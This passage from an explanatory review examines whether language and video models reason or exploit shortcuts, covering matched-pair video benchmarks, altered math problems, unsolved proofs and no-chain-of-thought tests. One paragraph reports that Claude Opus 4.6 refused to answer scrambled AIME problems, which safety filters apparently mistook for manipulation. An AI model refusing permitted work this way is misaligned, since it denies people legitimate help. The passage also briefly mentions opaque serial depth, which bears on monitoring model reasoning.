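Part of the trouble was the wording of the questions, which ChatGPT had helped to generate for 11 of the tasks. In one task, a model chooses between an action, its opposite and sometimes "Not sure", which is never correct. Some of the opposites make no sense, such as removing something *into* something. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 85.5% on this task without the video and 64.5% with it. In a counting task, the answer was 3 for 90 of the 200 questions. GPT-4o tended to answer 3, and scored 44.0% without the video, close to the best video model's 46.5%.

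Removing the answer options didn't solve the problem. Cores and colleagues had two language models mark open-ended answers to questions about videos, and the two often disagreed. When Llama 3 answered one set of questions without the videos, GPT-3.5 marked 29.1% of its answers correct and Llama 3 marked 51.9% correct. GPT-3.5 also gave full marks to a general list of desert plants that had nothing to do with the video. Chandak and colleagues got much better results with this kind of marking, but they used newer models, and some of their results were on mathematics problems, where it is clearer whether two answers match.

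Cores and colleagues therefore kept multiple choice and built a new benchmark, TVBench, with 2,654 questions in ten tasks. They made two main repairs:

- **Harder wrong answers.** The wrong options often describe things that also happen in the clip. The question "What did the person do first?" offers two actions, and the person does both. A question about a change of scene offers "From A to B" and "From B to A".
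- **Fixed templates.** An MVBench question asked what entertaining thing a dog did, and only one option mentioned a dog. The TVBench version asks where in the video the amusing part is, and always offers the beginning, the middle, the end or the whole video. Six of the tasks use a fixed set of options in this way.

| Accuracy (%) | Gemini 1.5 Pro, MVBench | Gemini 1.5 Pro, TVBench | Tarsier-34B, MVBench | Tarsier-34B, TVBench |
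|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 27.3 | 33.3 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| No video | 38.2 | 33.6 | 35.7 | 34.4 |
| One random frame | 48.5 | 36.3 | 45.1 | 35.0 |
| Shuffled frames | 56.8 | 36.1 | 61.2 | 38.0 |
| Reversed frames | 53.1 | 27.0 | 67.7 | 27.2 |
| Original video | 60.5 | 47.6 | 67.6 | 55.5 |

People scored 94.8% on a sample of 400 TVBench videos. Tarsier-34B, an open model, scored highest among the models tested, all of which date from 2024 or earlier.

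Cores and colleagues marked the reversed videos against the answers for the original videos, so the below-chance scores on them are a good sign. On a two-option task with opposite actions, such as putting on and taking off a jacket, Tarsier-34B scored 84.4% on the original clips and 19.1% on the reversed ones. The model must therefore have switched to the opposite action in most of the reversed clips.

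Some tasks have weaknesses that don't show in the averages. With one random frame, GPT-4o scored 62.1% on what a person did first, where chance is 50%. A frame may show traces of a finished action, such as an open cupboard. On a task about the order of steps in first-person videos, no model scored above 31% with the full video, where chance is 25%, so shuffling the frames could hardly have lowered the scores. People scored 90%, which is better evidence than the shuffling test that the answers are in the videos.

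### Similar clips with opposite answers

TVBench marks each question separately, so a model still gets credit for a right answer that it would have given to any clip. Scoring matched pairs together removes that credit. TempCompass (2024) creates pairs by editing a single video, for example by reversing it or changing its speed. Vinoground (2024) uses 1,000 short natural clips with captions. GPT-4o scored about 50% at matching clips and captions, and people scored about 90%.

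*A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea on a much larger scale. Its 55,000 items come from nine sources, including first-person video, recordings of robots and tests of intuitive physics from cognitive science. Each item has a partner with a similar-looking clip, the same question and the opposite answer, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. People scored 92.9%, the best open model scored 40.2%, and chance is 25%. If the model's errors on the two clips were independent, a score of 40.2% on pairs would mean it answered about 63% of single items correctly, since 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.40.

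According to Meta FAIR, these clips were matched automatically. That made the large number possible, but some pairs are probably less alike than pairs filmed for the purpose. A related benchmark, IntPhys 2, uses simulation to get closer matches. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) explains that each IntPhys 2 scene has four clips, two physically possible and two impossible.

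*TimeBlind* has 600 groups, each with two clips and two questions. In one group, a girl walks through a park, speeding up in one clip and slowing down in the other. The questions are whether she gradually speeds up and whether she gradually slows down. The correct answer therefore flips if either the clip or the question changes. A model receives one clip and one question at a time, and earns credit for the group only if it gets all four combinations right.

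The designers made the groups in three steps:

1. GPT-5 wrote descriptions of two clips that differ only in how something happens over time, together with the two questions.
2. People obtained matching clips. They filmed 58% of them, found 24% on the internet and made 18% with simulation software. Ten participants did the filming, with instructions to keep the people, objects, scene and camera angle the same.
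3. Two reviewers checked each group independently, and the designers kept it only if both approved every combination of clip and question.

Four other people then answered the questions. Each saw only one of the four combinations from any group, so they couldn't compare the clips either. Together they got 98.2% of the groups right. Gemini 3 Pro got 48.2%, GPT-5 got 46.3%, and the best open model, Molmo2-8B, got 31.2%.

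### The arithmetic of paired scoring

A model that gives the same answer to both clips of a pair gets one of them right, so it scores 50% on single items and 0% on pairs. A model that answers by coin flip also scores 50% on single items, but it gets both clips right in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs and all four answers right in 0.5⁴ = 6.25% of two-by-two groups. The table compares these two strategies with results from *TimeBlind*.

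| Correct (%) | Single items | Same question, both clips | Whole groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer to both clips | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | 6.25 |
| GPT-5, one random frame | 52.2 | 14.8 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5, video | 77.3 | 58.5 | 46.3 |
| People | 99.3 | 98.8 | 98.2 |

With one frame, GPT-5 did slightly better than a coin on single items and worse than a coin on pairs and groups. The reason follows from a simple identity. If a model answers one question about two clips, then

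$$\text{accuracy on single items} = P(\text{both right}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{exactly one right})$$

For GPT-5 with one frame, this gives 0.522 = 0.148 + ½ × 0.748. Each question has two options, and the correct one differs between the clips, so a model that is right about exactly one clip has given the same answer to both. GPT-5 did this for about 75% of the questions, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. It was evidently answering from the question and the scene, which are the same for both clips. A model that relies on such cues consistently should have a group score below chance.

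Paired scoring also penalizes random slips heavily. A model that understands every clip but gets one answer in ten wrong by accident scores 90% on single items, 81% on pairs and 66% on groups. GPT-5 got 46.3% of the groups right with the video, and the totals don't rule out that it understands all the clips but often slips. At its single-item accuracy of 77.3%, a model would get 0.773⁴ = 36% of the groups if each slip affected only one answer, and 0.773² = 60% if it misread whole clips and so got both questions about a clip wrong. GPT-5's score lies between these figures.

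The breakdown by type of question makes random slips a much less likely explanation, since they should have affected all types about equally. GPT-5 got 62.5% of the groups right on fine distinctions between actions, such as opening and closing, but only 21.4% on speed and 16.7% on force. Gemini 3 Pro got 57.1% on speed but 24.3% on the direction of movement, where GPT-5 got 40.0%. Some types contain few groups. The percentages for speed suggest that only 28 groups tested it, but the two models' scores still differ by ten groups. Asking every question several times would be a more direct check, since random slips should fall on different questions each time.

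### What a matched pair can still leave open

Matched pairs block any cue that both clips share, but a single frame can still differ between the clips if its position in the video is known. In one pair from *TimeBlind*, an apple turns from red to yellow in one clip and from yellow to red in the other. A model can get both clips right using only the last frame, if it can identify that frame as the last, without following the change. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes matched pairs as blocking solutions that rely only on appearance, but this solution needs only a little information about order in addition to appearance.

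Other pairs may not need order at all. One asks whether a person waves slightly or broadly, and a frame from the widest point of the wave could be enough to answer it. A random frame is a poor test for either shortcut. A stronger baseline would use the last frame, labelled as such, and a well-chosen frame. If a model passed many pairs with only the last frame, those pairs would still test whether it can tell a beginning from an end, but not whether it can follow a movement.

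### Scores of newer models

Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning*, tested newer models on several of these benchmarks. They also built their own, DyBench, with 1,507 pairs made by reversing clips, flipping them left to right, or joining two events in opposite orders.

| Accuracy (%) | TempCompass, items | TimeBlind, items | TimeBlind, groups | DyBench, items | DyBench, pairs |
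|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | 50.0 | 6.3 | 35.1 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.4 | 67.3 | 27.0 | 63.7 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.5 | 77.2 | 45.5 | 82.2 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.1 | 67.8 | 27.8 | 68.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after Du and colleagues' training | 77.4 | 71.7 | 36.0 | 72.5 | 58.1 |

The first three models are within two points of each other on TempCompass, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is far ahead on the other two benchmarks. Paired scoring widens its lead, but the model is already about ten points ahead when TimeBlind items are scored individually. Evidently, the choice of clips and questions matters as well as the scoring.

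Gemini 3.1 Pro also did much better on some parts of DyBench than on others. It got 92.3% of pairs right on reversible actions such as opening and closing, and 84.3% on the order of two events, but only 36.8% on the direction of movement. That fits Gemini 3 Pro's low score on direction in the earlier study. GPT-5.1 got 9.6% of the direction pairs right, where chance is 6.3%.

GPT-5 got 46.3% of the groups right in the original *TimeBlind* study, far more than GPT-5.1 did in the table. This doesn't show that GPT-5.1 is much worse, because the two studies tested models differently. Du and colleagues used different evaluation software and gave the models 32 frames per clip. The number of frames is unlikely to explain the gap, since GPT-5 got 48.3% with 32 frames in the original study, but prompts or model settings may explain some of it. Whatever the cause, a gap this large is a good reason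 to compare models only within one study.

The last row of the table shows that a model can learn to respond better to changes in a clip. During training, Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B an original clip and a flipped or reversed version. They rewarded it for correct answers about the original, for changing its answer when the edit should change it, and for keeping its answer when the edit was irrelevant, as with a question about colour. The model also improved from 59.7% to 70.5% on pairs that put two events in opposite orders, although its training had not included such edits. But the training data included questions from TVBench. If other developers do the same, later scores on TVBench will partly reflect practice on its questions.

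The strongest results come from Pei, Zhao and colleagues' *TempCloze* (2026), where the answer options are clips instead of text. A model receives the beginning and end of a video and picks the missing middle from four clips. In one version, the three wrong options are the correct clip played backwards, with its parts in a different order, or with a part repeated. ByteDance's Seed1.8 scored 93.75%, GPT-5.4 scored 65.2% and Claude 4.6 Opus scored 62.9%. People scored 97%, and chance is 25%.

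Seed1.8's score makes it hard to claim that video language models in general are insensitive to order. But the test has a possible shortcut. A reversed middle starts where the real one ends, so it may not match the end of the clip before it. A model could detect the mismatch by comparing still frames at the join, without recognizing which way anything moves. Pei and colleagues checked the exact boundary frames, and also found that four models they studied more closely relied heavily on the footage next to the gap.

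The objection about reversed movement applies less to another version of the test, in which the wrong options start too early, start too late or run too long. Seed1.8 scored 76.9% on this version, and people scored 98%. Seed1.8 got all three versions right for 70.8% of the videos, compared with 92% for people.

### Edited clips and missing frames

Making a matched clip can introduce unintended differences. A reversed video of someone pouring water looks strange, and a model may fail on it for that reason. Du and colleagues report accuracy on the original clips separately, and there are as many edited clips as originals, so accuracy on the edited clips can be calculated. GPT-5.1 scored 76.7% on the originals and 63.7% overall, so it must have scored about 50.7% on the edited clips. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures are 88.3% and 76.1%.

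These gaps have at least two possible explanations. The models may have failed to use what the clip shows and assumed that events took their usual course, as GPT-4o did when it put the ashes after the fire in Ahn and colleagues' rearranged videos. Or the edits may have disrupted the models' processing more generally, in which case we would learn little from the gaps about how they handle normal video. A model's paired score would fall in either case.

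Signs of editing could also help a model guess the answer. If most of the original clips showed doors opening, most of the reversed clips would show doors closing, and a model could learn that strange-looking footage means "closing". Starting with equal numbers of opening and closing clips keeps signs of editing from predicting the answer.

Filming both clips avoids strange footage, but two recordings are never identical. *TimeBlind* tested whether the leftover differences mattered by using CLIP to compare the frames of each pair. GPT-5 got 45.6% of the groups right among the 30% with the most similar clips and 47.8% among the 30% with the least similar, so it gained little, if anything, from the extra differences. It did worse on simulated clips, getting 39.1% of those groups right, compared with 47.4% for filmed clips and 49.3% for clips from the internet. Gemini 3 Pro scored between 47%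 and 49% on all three, so simulated clips are not harder for every model.

Missing frames are a more serious concern. The clips last 8.5 seconds on average, and the main test sampled one frame per second, so a model received eight or nine stills. That may be too few to tell a gentle push from a forceful one. Sampling five frames per second raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 48.2% to 56.2%, Qwen3-VL-235B's from 25.8% to 35.0% and GPT-5's from 46.3% to 51.0%. All three scores fell at ten frames per second. Sparse sampling accounts for some of the gap between models and people, but even the best of these scores is 42 points below the human score.

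The fairest comparison would give people and models the same stills. Hradil and Sánchez Villegas came close to this in their test with swapped neighbouring frames, where people and small open models both saw short sequences of stills and people did far better. They had also removed neighbouring frames that looked almost the same. Qwen3-VL-8B, the best model overall, did only slightly better when the swapped frames looked very different. When asked to locate the swap, it tended to choose the second position wherever the swap was.

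## Altered and new problems for language models

An experimenter can change one word of a text problem without leaving signs of editing, and the model still receives the whole problem. This makes matched pairs much easier to produce in text than in video. Take an invented problem:

*Nadia buys five notebooks for £20 in total. Each costs the same. How much does the first one cost?*

| Change | New text | Correct answer | What an answer of £4 would suggest |
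|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | £4 | – |
| Names | "Omar buys five mugs" | £4 | Little, since the model may have calculated it or remembered it |
| Number | "for £30 in total" | £6 | The model remembered the original answer |
| Method | "Each costs £1 more than the one before" | £2 | The model divided by five out of habit, or remembered the answer |
| Missing premise | "Each costs the same" deleted | Impossible to tell | The model assumed equal prices |

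Changing the names should not affect the answer. A new total changes the answer but not the method, which is still to divide by five. The last two changes make that method wrong.

A model that had memorised the original answer would still get the version with Omar right. Changing names can therefore reveal that irrelevant details easily mislead a model, but it can fail to detect a model that relies on memory. The version with the missing premise is the hardest to judge, because many people would also answer £4, since notebooks bought together often cost the same. This version therefore partly tests whether a model takes the question literally.

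### New rules for familiar tasks

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues altered the rules of whole tasks. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 15 is 42, but in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and a carried 1 is worth nine, the answer is 43. A model that has learned a general method of addition should be able to adapt. The researchers also altered ten other tasks. For example, they invented a version of the programming language Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, and they swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops in chess. Tests that rename the actions in planning problems use a similar idea.

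A model could fail such a task just because it hadn't understood the new rule, so the researchers added a simpler question to test whether it had. For base 9, they asked which number comes next, so a model had to know that 28 is followed by 30.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the familiar versions. Wu, Qiu and colleagues concluded that the models relied at least partly on procedures that work only under the usual rules. Lack of practice could produce a similar gap in people. Someone who has added in base 10 since childhood will probably make more mistakes in base 9, even if they fully understand it. The models' successes are informative too, because a model that could only recite base-10 sums would get a base-9 sum wrong whenever it involved a carry.

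### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) altered problems from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-problem test. They kept the new numbers close to the original range so that the arithmetic would not become harder.

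The same model could get quite different scores on these tests. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign of fragile reasoning, but random slips could produce a spread of this size. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, the standard deviation of its score on 100 problems is

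$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

or 4 points. The best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart. The spread would be smaller if the model always solved some problems and never solved others. The variation therefore shows that these models sometimes fail on problems they can usually solve, but it doesn't show that particular numbers confuse them.

Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than the middle of their range on the altered ones. Random slips are a poor explanation, since chance alone should have put about half of the models below the middle. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data. However, all the models took the same 100 original problems, so if those happened to have slightly easier numbers, most of the models would have benefited. For GPT-4o, the drop in score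 from the original to the altered problems was already negligible in 2024.

A more direct test is to check whether models still give the old answer after a problem is changed. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, changed one number in school problems that three small reasoning models had solved without writing a chain of thought. The models then gave the old answer to 27–32% of the English problems when they again answered without a chain, and to 16–25% when they wrote one first. These figures overstate memorisation, because the models had ten attempts at each problem and about 10% of the edits left the correct answer unchanged. Still, the lower rate with a chain is what we would expect if the written working involves real calculation.

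Small models can also fail when a problem is changed in ways that don't affect the answer. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) replaced the names in some GSM8K problems and rewrote the numbers in others, for example as "5 dollars" instead of "$5". Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters solved the original but failed the altered version in 18–27% of the pairs with new names and 40–63% of those with rewritten numbers.

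Some of these failures may again be slips. If a model has probability $p$ of solving each version, and its slips on the two are independent, it will solve the first and fail the second with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%. Slips could therefore explain most of the failures on problems with new names, but not all of the failures on problems with rewritten numbers.

Stronger models cope much better with altered problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) altered the same 100 problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues used. The figures below give extra weight to the versions whose text changed most.

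| Score (%) | Original problems | Reworded | Irrelevant sentences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0 | 96.5 | 96.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3 | 91.7 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3 | 86.7 | 68.3 |

The last column is the most interesting because irrelevant information caused the largest losses in *GSM-Symbolic*, where adding one clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer lowered models' performance by up to 65%. Golsefid's additions barely affected the two stronger models in the table. But the comparison is not exact, since sentences that are merely on the same topic may be easier to ignore than a clause written to look relevant.

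### When the old method no longer works

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares the effect of changing a problem's numbers with that of changing the method needed to solve it. The study used 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a set of American competition problems. PhD students with mathematical training wrote two new versions of each problem, one that could be solved by the original method and one that could not. They changed as little of the text as possible while giving both versions new answers.

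| Correct (%) | Original | Same method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

In one problem, three of ten people at a round table are picked at random, and the question is how likely they are to be sitting next to one another. The answer is 1/12. In the new version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter has to be sitting next to both of the others. When the three are sitting together, the second presenter is in the middle a third of the time, so the answer falls to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts. In some of the other attempts, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

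Huang, Guo and colleagues say the new-method problems are harder, since they asked for versions that needed deeper mathematics. A model that used no shortcuts might therefore also have lost 16 points. The models' wrong answers help to show whether shortcuts or difficulty caused the drop. When Rahman reversed video clips, most of the errors would have been right for the original clip. The pattern was much weaker on the new-method problems, where fewer than 10% of the errors repeated the original answer for 15 of the 18 models.

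That count misses cases where a model applies the old method but gets a third answer. The researchers read 20 wrong solutions from each of two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorised methods or assumptions. If the 40% rate held for all 60 of o1-mini's errors on these problems, memorisation would account for 24 of them. The model solved 44 fewer new-method problems than originals, so memorisation might explain roughly half of the drop. This estimate is rough because it relies on only 20 solutions.

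Another of their experiments controls for difficulty by giving models the same altered problems twice, first alone and then with the original problem and its solution as an example. With the example, the models solved many new-method problems they had failed before, but they also failed many they had previously solved. Most models gained less than 5 points overall. Some of the new failures must be random errors, but the rest suggest that a familiar solution can mislead a model on a problem it can solve.

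Paired scoring would show how often a model solved all three versions of a problem. The percentages in the table don't reveal this, but they do set limits. If $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are a model's accuracies on the three versions, then

$$a_1 + a_2 + a_3 - 2 \;\le\; P(\text{all three right}) \;\le\; \min(a_1, a_2, a_3)$$

o1-mini solved between 68% and 78% of the problems in all three versions. One version needed a new method, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that o1-mini only recites methods. For GPT-4o the range is 0% to 39%, so we can say much less about it.

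### Children's puzzles with a twist

In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found much larger drops on far easier problems. Their annotators collected simple puzzles in Chinese, many for children, and changed a phrase or two so that the solution needed a completely different idea. In one puzzle, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

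DeepSeek-R1 solved 86.5% of the 158 original text puzzles and 22.7% of the altered ones. OpenAI's o1 fell from 86.1% to 29.9%. Long chains of thought didn't help on the altered puzzles, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25.1% with them and 26.8% without. Part of the gap arises because the researchers deliberately chose originals that leading models could already solve.

A model might also have treated the change as a typing error and answered the question the user seemed to have meant. To test this, Yan and colleagues told the models that the problem was correct and to take it literally. This raised o1's score to 41.0%, but the average drop across the models only shrank from 52 to 47 points. Treating the change as a typing error therefore explains only a small part of the drop, unless the models disregarded the instruction.

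People fall for trick questions too, especially ones that resemble a familiar riddle. To signal that the puzzles might be altered, the researchers first showed the models five other altered puzzles with solutions. With these examples, o1 scored 43.9%, about half its score on the original puzzles. A fair test of whether people do better would have them solve the same puzzles with and without the examples.

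### Questions that can't be answered

The models did worst on the 32 altered text puzzles that have no solution. Without help, o1 recognised 13.8% of them, GPT-4.5 13.1% and DeepSeek-R1 3.1%. When Yan and colleagues combined the instruction to read literally with one example of an unsolvable puzzle, GPT-4.5 rose to 58.1% and o1 to 41.3%, but DeepSeek-R1 reached only 11.3%. GPT-4.5 could evidently recognise many unsolvable puzzles but usually didn't without help, much as GPT-4o could follow the order of unrelated video clips but didn't do so with familiar events.

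Golsefid also included unanswerable questions, and the results depended heavily on what was wrong with the question. When essential information was missing, all four models noticed in 92–95% of cases. Even GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, did well, so progress since 2025 is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference from the results on the Chinese puzzles. A gap in a plain arithmetic problem is probably easier to notice than a twist in a well-known riddle.

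When a question rested on an impossible premise, three of the models objected in only 7–8% of cases and otherwise mostly did the arithmetic and gave a number. These low rates may not show a serious failure of reasoning. The weakest model, Phi-4-mini, objected in 47% of cases, which is odd if the test measures reasoning ability. The prompt also told the models to return a final number. If a question mentions a shop that opens for 30 hours a day, someone who has to give a number may reasonably accept the premise and multiply by 30.

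### Which gaps have closed

Models from 2024 already handled new numbers well in many cases, and the best models tested since then handle new wording well. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) disguises problems from the AIME mathematics competition in 13 ways without changing the underlying problem. Some versions run the words backwards, some wind the text up and down the columns of a grid, and some alternate two problems word by word. The model received an explanation of how to recover the original for every disguise except a simple one that inserted "not not" before some words.

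GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Two small open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate it. Claude's average loss is therefore close to those of the small models, but it is very weak evidence about Claude's mathematical ability.

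The open models' losses also may not reflect weak mathematics, because a model must decode a disguised problem before solving it and can fail at that first step. Decoding uses part of the model's 32,000-token limit, and the researchers counted an answer that reached the limit as wrong. Some disguises also split words into single characters, which language models handle less easily than whole words.

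Averages can also hide trouble with particular problems. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, wrote the solutions to olympiad problems as short programs, so that they could generate new versions and compute the answers. They published a selection of the drops they found:

| Model | Change to one problem | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
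| GPT-5.2 | Reworded | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Typing errors added | 60% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | Names changed | 60% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | Made unsolvable | 100% | 10% |

Each row describes a single problem, and the researchers chose these rows because they show large drops. The round figures suggest about ten attempts at each version. If so, a fall from six successes to three would happen by chance about one time in eight if the two versions were equally hard, and a search through many problems and models will find several such falls. The drop from 100% to 10%, again on a problem without a solution, is much too large to explain this way.

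*RIDE* (2025) reports an average drop of 21.7% across 23 models on problems altered to be harder. This figure is relative, which makes losses by weak models look large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 16.7% to 3.3% on one set of problems, which counts as an 80% drop although it is only 13 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90% on one set and 100% on the other both before and after the changes, while GPT-5 lost some accuracy.

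The newest models in these studies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, were no longer leading by the end of 2026. The low scores on the Chinese puzzles come from models of early 2025 and may be badly out of date. A repeat of that experiment would be cheap, but a fair one would need new puzzles, because the originals have been public since then.

### Problems nobody had solved

When a model solves a new version of an old problem, some doubt always remains, because its training data may have included something very similar. Using a problem that nobody has solved removes most of that doubt. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check.

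The model can't have recalled these solutions unless somebody had already solved the problem in an obscure paper. It is also unlikely to have found them by luck. A model can guess the right answer from four options, but a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or earlier results. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but doesn't have to judge whether the proof is valid.

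The model surely recalled known theorems and techniques, as mathematicians do, but it combined them into a proof that nobody had written before. That is much stronger evidence of reasoning than a high score on GSM8K, and it shows that language models can do more than reproduce solutions from their training data.

A finished proof reveals little about how the model found it, because different methods could produce the same proof. The model may have chosen a promising route by considering where each step would lead, which is planning in the sense used here, or it may have tried many routes and kept the one that worked.

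A proof doesn't show how reliable the model is, either. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. That is a remarkable rate for problems of this kind, but it doesn't show whether the model admitted it was stuck on the others or produced convincing but faulty proofs. The successes also don't show whether it would notice a missing premise in a problem about notebooks.

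Matched pairs could help here too. An experimenter could take a theorem the model has proved, remove a condition so that the statement becomes false, and ask for a proof of the new statement. A proof checker would reject any faulty proof, and the experimenter could count how often the model identifies the statement as false.

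## Deleting or corrupting a model's written reasoning

Every test so far changes a model's input. When a language model writes a chain of thought, an experimenter can also edit that text before the model answers. This isn't possible with C3D, the classifier in Huang and colleagues' single-frame experiments, because it produces no readable text between receiving the clip and giving the label.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's written reasoning leads to its answers or only rationalizes them. They took chains of thought that a 175-billion-parameter model had written for eight multiple-choice tests and cut them short, inserted mistakes, reworded them or replaced them with dots.

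### Answering without a chain

The nearest counterpart to a single-frame baseline is to make a model answer immediately, without written reasoning. If it does as well this way as with a chain of thought, the benchmark doesn't require written reasoning from that model, but it may still require several steps of computation inside the network. A transformer sends each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before it has to produce text. Writing down an intermediate result lets the model exceed this limit, because the result becomes input for another pass through the layers. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a proxy for this limit, based on the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through readable text.

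| Accuracy (%), Lanham and colleagues' model | Without a chain | With a chain |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA, algebra problems | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA, logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam | 42 | 43 |
| HellaSwag | 71 | 66 |
| ARC, easier questions | 96 | 96 |

This baseline is harder to run on reasoning models. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) skipped the thinking stage of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by filling it with one sentence saying that the thinking was finished. On two sets of theorem-proving tasks, the model did about as well as usual with less than a third of the tokens. On problems from the AMC 2023 mathematics competition, with a limit of 700 tokens, it scored 51.3% without the thinking stage and 28.9% with it.

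The model still wrote out a step-by-step solution after skipping the thinking stage, so these scores don't measure how it performs with no written reasoning. Writing out a solution can make a very large difference, as it did for DeepSeek-V3.1 in Chen, Liao and colleagues' shuffling experiments. The 700-token limit also cut off many chains before the thinking was finished, so the 28.9% partly reflects incomplete chains. With no limit, the thinking stage usually helped on a first attempt at mathematics and coding problems. Some reasoning models produce the thinking stage even when instructed to skip it, according to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025).

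How much written reasoning helps depends on the task. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) cites a benchmark with 72 domains in which thinking adds little or nothing, and lists factual recall and general knowledge among the tasks that gain least. Arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games usually benefit from thinking. *AdaptThink* (2025) found notable benefits only on challenging problems.

Which problems are challenging has changed quickly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) gives these scores for two OpenAI models that had to answer without a chain:

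| Accuracy without a chain (%) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GSM1k, school mathematics problems | 84 | 97 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 64 | 89 |
| ARC-AGI-1, puzzles with coloured grids | 28 | 92 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle on a grid | 3 | 15 |

School mathematics evidently no longer requires written reasoning from the strongest models, although small models may still need it.

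The post also estimates a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which the model succeeds half the time. Its estimate for Astra is between 8 minutes and an hour, and the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for mathematics alone was 30 minutes. The post's range is uncertain because it depends heavily on an assumption. Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the benchmarks, so the researchers added ten imaginary ones, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that it would fail them all. This lowered the central estimate from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes. One commenter objected that Astra might well solve half of real tasks lasting 2 to 4 hours. The horizon also varied from about 15 seconds on KenKen to 2.6 hours on a test of spotting sabotage, and a single figure doesn't show these large differences.

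A smaller, informal experiment is easier to interpret. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning...*, asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor was the one whose name a certain city's airport bears. The city was always Belgrade, but some questions described it in a roundabout way:

| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
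|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

All four questions have the same answer, so a habit of guessing that element would work equally well on each. Astra did worse as the number of steps grew, as we would expect if it worked through them internally and sometimes failed at one. With 20 or 50 attempts per question, the difference between 100% and 20% is too large to be chance, though the difference between 70% and 62% could be. Subramani made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised them, and OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens. Astra was apparently reasoning without writing anything down.

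### Cutting the chain short

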